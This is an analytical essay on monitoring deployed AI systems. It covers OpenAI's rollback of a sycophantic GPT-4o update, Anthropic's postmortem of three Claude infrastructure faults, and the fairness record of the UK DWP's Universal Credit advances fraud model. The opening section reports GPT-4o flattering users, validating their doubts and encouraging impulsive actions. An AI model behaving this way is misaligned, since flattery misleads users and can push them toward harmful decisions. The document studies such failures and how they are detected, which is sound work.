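On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

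*OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's forum, recounts that some expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". But the company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI decided to go ahead. None of the release tests measured flattery. The trial was a poor substitute because it showed what users liked, and many people like being flattered.

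Within two days of the release, OpenAI had concluded from complaints and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on the night of 27 April as a quick fix and started restoring the previous version the next day. The fault lasted about four days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the previous version back by 29 April, and paying users were due to get it that day.

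OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and give more weight to testers' impressions. It would also let some users volunteer to try updates early. Most importantly, a problem with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the measurements looked good.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

Anthropic took much longer to find three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the faults were in the systems that ran the models. The models themselves hadn't changed. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* lists the dates of the fixes.

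| Fault | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Software sent some requests to servers meant for very long prompts | 5 August | 4 September; 16 September on Google Cloud and 18 September on Amazon's service |
| A wrong setting put stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese ones, into English replies | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler error sometimes made the software overlook the likeliest next token | 25–26 August | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

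The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and only started investigating late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody connected the increase with that day's change. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

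Anthropic's checks included standard benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and initial releases to a small group. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the mistake doesn't show up in a test of only the final answer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Afterwards, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests, began running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and worked on tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. It also replaced the fast approximate calculation behind the third fault with an exact one.

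Some users suspected that Anthropic had lowered quality to save money. In a notice quoted by Willison (2025), the company denied this and said it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand. An outside test couldn't have settled that question, and it might not have found the first fault early. A check of 15 random requests had only an 11% chance of including a misrouted one when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, and a 93% chance when 16% did.

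### Who acts on an alarm

In both incidents, someone had evidence of a fault before the company acted on it. OpenAI had no rule that let its testers' concern stop the release. At Anthropic, the jump in complaints didn't lead anyone to reverse the change made that day. A better statistical test would not have fixed either problem.

An operator therefore needs a named person who receives the alarm and has the authority to restrict the system, including at night and on weekends. It also needs a written threshold, so that nobody argues about what counts as serious while customers are getting wrong answers. For example, a bank might grade 200 replies about fees each day and send all fee questions to staff if six or more are wrong. If 1% of replies are normally wrong, this threshold would cause a false alarm about once every 60 days.

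Finally, the operator needs a way to recover from a bad change. OpenAI could end its problem quickly because it still had the previous version. A bank can keep its previous fraud model and the previous version of its chatbot's instructions ready to use. But it can't undo a change the provider makes to its servers, so it should have an alternative, such as another provider's model it has already tested, or employees who can take over the riskiest questions.

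### When periodic review is enough

The value of frequent checks depends on how many people a fault can reach. If a company reviews its chatbot once a month, a fault that starts at a random time will go unnoticed for 15 days on average. If the fault makes an extra 1% of replies wrong, a bank that sends 50,000 replies a day would misinform an average of 7,500 customers before the review, while a small airline that sends 50 a day would misinform seven or eight. The airline could reasonably spend its money on a careful monthly reading of its conversations rather than on more frequent checks.

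Daily checks are even less useful when labels arrive slowly. A benefits agency's fraud model might flag 20 claims a month, half of them correctly, with each investigation taking six months. If the model's precision fell to 30%, the agency would need about 47 resolved cases to have an 80% chance of noticing. It would take more than two months to flag that many claims and another six to investigate them. Reviewing the results every quarter would add about six weeks to this delay on average, while a daily chart of precision would mostly show noise.

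The agency should still run some checks daily, such as whether a data feed has failed or the number of flags has suddenly doubled, because these need no labels and take almost no work. When it knows that something has changed, it should test the model without waiting for the next review. How often to check also depends on the stakes, as well as the volume. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that operators should set a separate limit for each kind of serious failure, with a much lower one for irreversible actions than for answers that users can easily verify. A chatbot that can cancel a customer's ticket may need a check before every cancellation, even if it handles only a few a week.

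Periodic review can also find problems that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's testers did by talking to the model. A bank that monitors its chatbot every hour should still have people read a sample of whole conversations every few months, without a checklist, and note anything that seems wrong.

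## Does outside scrutiny find what an operator's own monitoring misses?

The argument for independent examination assumes that an operator's staff will miss faults in their own model or keep quiet about them. Welfare-fraud detection is the best place to test this assumption because more of the record is public. Banks can usually keep their results private, but public agencies have to answer to auditors, legislators and people who make freedom-of-information requests. Most of the public record concerns whether a model treats some groups of claimants worse than others.

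### Two ways to compare groups

An auditor can compare groups by referral rate, the share of each group's claims that the model sends for review, and by precision, the share of those referrals that prove correct. Suppose a model scores 1,000 claims from younger people and 1,000 from older people.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent for review | 20 | 40 |
| Referrals that prove correct | 10 | 12 |
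| Honest claimants sent for review | 10 | 28 |
| Referral rate | 2% | 4% |
| Share of referrals correct | 50% | 30% |

The model refers older claimants twice as often as younger ones, but those referrals are only 0.6 times as likely to be correct. It therefore finds 20% more fraud among older claimants (2 × 0.6 = 1.2), but also sends 2.8 times as many honest ones for review. If 24 of the 40 referrals of older claimants had been correct instead of 12, the referral rates would be the same, but the extra referrals would be much easier to defend.

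Economists call the second comparison an outcome test, an idea associated with Gary Becker. If a model's referrals from one group are correct less often, it may be referring people in that group on weaker evidence. The test isn't conclusive, because the rates can differ even when the model applies the same threshold to everyone. For example, if the model refers everyone whose risk of fraud is above 20%, and the younger group includes some blatant frauds with a risk near 100%, the model's referrals from that group will be correct more often.

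### The UK model before 2025

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait several weeks for their first payment, so they can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance, which they later repay. In 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, reported about 100,000 suspected frauds in the first 18 months of online applications, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

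DWP responded with several controls, including a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. If the model rates a request as high-risk, an employee reviews it and decides whether to pay. The NAO says DWP began using the model in May 2022. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, an earlier NAO report put the start in 2021–22. The earlier date may include a trial.

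DWP was reluctant to publish results. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, a minister refused to release trial results, saying fraudsters could use them. According to another answer carried by Parallel Parliament, given in early 2024 after members of a parliamentary committee had asked about bias, screening of DWP's models had "not identified any areas of concern".

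A DWP fairness analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The public learned of this only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom-of-information law later that year. DWP had blacked out which groups were affected and said it had no immediate concerns of unfair treatment.

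The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, also pressed for this information and recommended that DWP publish specific figures on how its models affected claimants. DWP refused, saying the figures could help fraudsters. PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims* reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, disputed this. In January 2025, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*, the committee asked again for the fairness results. It offered to receive them in confidence if necessary, which answered DWP's objection about fraudsters.

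### The July 2025 assessment

DWP published its first detailed figures on 17 July 2025 in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. In that year, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. Its analysts randomly selected one request from each person who had made several, then compared each group with the largest group in the same category. They counted a referral as correct if an employee declined to pay the advance.

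| Group | Compared with | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of shares correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
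| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every ratio except the 0.97 differs from 1 by more than chance would explain. DWP also calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25. The figure of 49.24 is less alarming than it looks, because people over 65 can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1% of the data.

The oldest group's ratio is still informative, because no group's referral rate can exceed 100%. If the oldest group's rate was 49.24 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, the rate for people aged 35 to 44 was at most about 2%. By the same reasoning, the model referred at most 5.7% of requests from people aged 55 to 65. DWP keeps the number of referrals secret, so outsiders have little more than ratios to work with.

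The clearest problem is with claimants aged 55 to 65. The model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were correct little more than half as often. DWP acknowledged that the model was working less well for older groups than it would expect.

DWP counts a result as good if both ratios move in the same direction. Couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1, but they do badly on the outcome test. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 single claimants and 20 of those referrals are correct. At DWP's ratios, it would refer 83 of every 10,000 couples and be right about four. About 80 honest requests in each group would go to review, but the reviews would catch only a fifth as much fraud among couples. The model is also less likely to refer people who report an illness, but those referrals are correct only about half as often as other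 people's. DWP called both results good. They may have innocent explanations, but they deserve the same investigation as the results by age.

The UK's Equality Act protects nine characteristics against discrimination, but DWP could analyse only age. Its data on the other eight come from an optional questionnaire, and the share of people referred by the model who answered it was below DWP's minimum of 70%. The assessment therefore has no results for race, sex, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, or marriage and civil partnership. DWP warns against using reported illness as a proxy for disability, or being in a couple as a proxy for marriage. According to Trendall, Amnesty International complained to the Public Accounts Committee that DWP might have made its systems impossible to test for discrimination. DWP could at least partly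 fill the gap by surveying a random sample of the people it refers and following up those who don't reply.

### Whether the model is worth keeping

DWP decided to keep the model and retrain it, and gave several reasons. An employee always makes the decision, without seeing the score or being told that a model sent the case. Requests that the model refers and an employee then approves are delayed by a median of one day. DWP also calculates that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection at finding fraud, so using it spares other claimants from checks.

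Keeping the score from employees is a sensible precaution against automation bias. DWP also mixes low-risk requests in with the high-risk ones, so employees can't assume every case is suspicious. The delay figure is less reassuring, because it leaves out honest people whose requests DWP wrongly declined. Claimants in the over-referred groups were also more likely to have to find additional evidence, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, and a delay measured in days doesn't include that work.

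The comparison with random selection is hard to check. DWP says it combined random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions" and compared the model's referrals with the result. If this means half the sample was high-risk, the ratio could be no higher than 2, apart from sampling error, because the sample would have half the fraud rate of the model's referrals even if nobody in the low-risk half committed fraud. The reported ratio is 2.9, so DWP presumably drew the same fraction of each kind or weighted the results afterwards, but it doesn't say which.

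A ratio of 2.9 also doesn't show how often the model is right. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 came to between £0 and £60 million, or at most 7.5% of the money paid. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, 2.9 times that would be about 22%, so at least three in four referrals would end with DWP paying the advance. This estimate is rough because it treats a share of money as a share of requests.

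The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, published on 22 October 2025, states that the model over-referred people aged 45 and above and non-UK nationals. The NAO took this from analysis published by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and didn't mention couples in its summary. The report also puts the model's savings at £4.4 million since May 2022 and states that DWP was developing four more models.

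MPs also obtained a figure for the model's savings. After a hearing on 4 December, DWP's most senior official, Peter Schofield, wrote to the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that employees then rejected (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). DWP's fairness assessment had said that the model "contributed to more than halving" the scale of advances fraud. But its direct savings, under £1.7 million a year, were small compared with losses that had once been £65 million or more a year. Schofield credited DWP's wider controls with preventing much more. He also admitted that DWP has no programme of random checks to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent, so nobody knows how much fraud the model misses. Nobody outside DWP knows whether the model has cost more than it saved.

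A few days later DWP published a transparency record for the model, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP withheld 17 of the record's fields, including the number of requests the model handles and where its training data came from.

No fairness assessment for 2025–26 appears to have been published by mid-November 2026. In September the Public Accounts Committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, about an "effectiveness assessment" of the model. Measuring effectiveness doesn't require comparing groups, so it can't by itself replace the second fairness analysis that DWP promised after retraining.

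### How nationality can matter without being an input

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU and some other European citizens living in the UK, looked into claims that the model discriminated by nationality. It visited DWP and saw classified material. It closed the case on 6 August 2026 after satisfying itself that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model" (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)).

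That finding is compatible with DWP's figure of 2.27, because other inputs can be related to nationality. DWP doesn't disclose its inputs, so this example uses an invented one, whether the claimant has recently moved house. Suppose the model refers 10% of recent movers and 1% of everyone else, whatever their nationality, and changing a claimant's nationality never changes her score. If 10% of UK nationals and 40% of non-UK nationals have recently moved, the model refers 1.9% of UK nationals and 4.6% of non-UK nationals, a rate 2.4 times as high.

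The share of correct referrals was nearly equal in the two groups (DWP's figure is 0.97), so the outcome test gives little evidence that the model used a lower threshold for non-UK nationals. DWP contradicts itself on this point. One paragraph calls the shares "equivalent", while another says that referrals of non-UK nationals were less likely to be correct, which DWP's own table doesn't support. But honest non-UK nationals had to go through the review more than twice as often as honest UK nationals.

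Another possible cause is that DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. If employees used to decline requests from foreign nationals whose papers were slow to arrive, the model would learn that similar requests were risky. If employees kept declining such requests, its referrals would look correct and the 0.97 would be too high. DWP raises a third possibility, that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Some of the "non-UK nationals" in its data may be thieves using a false identity.

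An examiner with access to the model and the logs could separate these causes. She could remove one input at a time to see which ones widen the gap, and have a second team recheck a sample of declined requests. The IMA doesn't mention such tests in its published decision. It concludes that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage, but outsiders can't check that conclusion because DWP's published figures group all non-UK nationals together.

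### Reviews and investigations

On 9 October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims DWP's models had referred "for investigation" each year since 2023, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The answer on 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it included none of the figures he had asked for.

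The answer can be true, because the advances model refers requests to an employee for review before payment, and a fraud investigation is a separate, more serious step. But a review can lead to an investigation. According to a diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), employees who think a flagged claim may be fraudulent pass it on for further investigation. The answer therefore depends on the word "directly". News reports often blur the distinction between review and investigation by saying that the model chooses whom to investigate. An MP who wanted the numbers would do better to ask about referrals for review.

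The distinction also matters for DWP's newest model. DWP checks existing Universal Credit claims through Targeted Case Reviews, and had reviewed 1.15 million claims this way by March 2025. In December 2024 a minister said DWP did not use algorithmic risk scores to choose cases (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024)). By November 2026 it was testing a model on live claims to help choose them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Sarah Healey, who now holds Schofield's post, said employees would still make the decisions and DWP would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly.

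Critics at the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, pointed out that only 21% of Targeted Case Reviews find a payment error. That figure describes the reviews in general, so it isn't evidence about the new model's accuracy, and a payment error isn't necessarily fraud. The National Audit Office gives a similar rate of 20% for 2024–25, below the 24% that DWP found when it checked claims at random for its annual statistics. DWP replies that the random checks count any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones.

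The group also said that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. DWP's 2025 figures support this for older and non-UK claimants. There is no direct measure of disability, and the model referred people who reported an illness much less often than it referred others.

DWP could test whether the new model helps by choosing some cases for review with the model and others with its present method, then counting errors the same way in both groups. It would need about 1,700 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 25% in the share of reviews that find an error. That is a tiny fraction of the reviews it already does, though comparing age groups or nationalities would take more.

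### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Outsiders had much more access to the model in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used machine learning to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model itself through freedom-of-information requests, as they explained in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The city also released, apparently by accident, data on people it had investigated.

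The journalists had the model on their own computers, so they could change one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed. The model used 315 inputs, including gender, age and command of Dutch. They found that being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch could all raise a person's risk score, which nobody could have learned from a table of referral ratios. Their evidence on accuracy was weaker, because the labels came only from people the city had chosen to investigate.

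However, Rotterdam's independent audit office had already warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. The journalists' main contribution was to show, two years later, how the bias worked.

Amsterdam tried to avoid the same mistakes when it built Smart Check, a model that chose welfare applications for closer examination. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reports that the city chose a readable type of model with 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's own tests still found that the first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so its engineers reweighted the training cases to even out the errors.

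This worked on past data. In 2023 the city piloted the model on real applications for three months, and the bias reappeared in the other direction. The model wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals and more women. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing cases, and the city ended the project.

Here the operator found both faults itself, before the model went into regular use. It had set out to measure the errors by group, decided in advance that the model had to outperform caseworkers, and was willing to stop. Outsiders were involved throughout, including consultants and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates that opposed the project, but they didn't find the faults.

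### Who found what

On detection alone, the UK record supports internal monitoring more than its critics usually allow. DWP's own analysts found the disparity when they measured differences between groups in February 2024, before anyone outside had the data to do so. The NAO and the IMA reported no new statistical fault, and the NAO's summary omits the poor results for couples that appear in DWP's own tables.

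But DWP's detection of the problem led to little change until outsiders got involved. In early 2024 Parliament was told that there were no areas of concern. DWP published figures that named the groups only after a charity had asked it to release the analysis and MPs had pressed it for more than a year. Its promise to retrain the model appeared in the same document. DWP may have planned the retraining anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that publicity caused it. Outside pressure may also have led to the internal analysis, since MPs were asking about bias the month before DWP carried it out.

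Outsiders also did better when they did not have to rely on assurances. The Rotterdam journalists had the model, so they could show which characteristics raised a score. MPs, who could summon DWP's most senior official, got the savings figure. The IMA is independent, but the evidence it saw is secret, so the public can't verify its finding any more easily than DWP's.

These cases can't show how often operators miss faults. The three governments attracted attention partly because something had gone wrong or because they were unusually open. An agency that never tested its model by group and was never asked for the results would leave no record to compare.

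### A fair comparison

A better test would have an agency's staff and an outside team examine the same model separately. Both would have the logs, and each would submit a dated list of faults before seeing the other's. Suppose the staff find ten faults, the outsiders find eight, and six are on both lists. The outsiders have found two that the staff missed. The overlap also gives an estimate of the total, by a method that biologists use to count animals:

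estimated faults = (staff's faults × outsiders' faults) / faults on both lists.

If one team finds 10 faults and another finds 8, with 6 on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13. The teams have found 12 between them, so perhaps one remains. If only two faults were on both lists, the estimate would be 40, and the teams would have missed more than half. The formula assumes that a fault found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, obvious faults will turn up on both lists, so the real total is probably higher. Planting a few known faults in a copy of the model would help correct for this.

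Researchers would need to do this with perhaps 30 or 40 models from different agencies, chosen at random from a public register instead of from the news. They would also follow each fault for a year to see whether the agency fixed it. Half the agencies would publish the results and half would keep them internal, to separate the effect of finding a fault from the effect of making it public.

The main open question about the advances model is whether fraud really is more common in requests from non-UK nationals and people over 55, or whether the model only treats them as if it were. DWP could answer this much sooner by reviewing random requests from each group, regardless of score. If about 5% were fraudulent, 2,000 reviews per group would measure the rate to within one percentage point.
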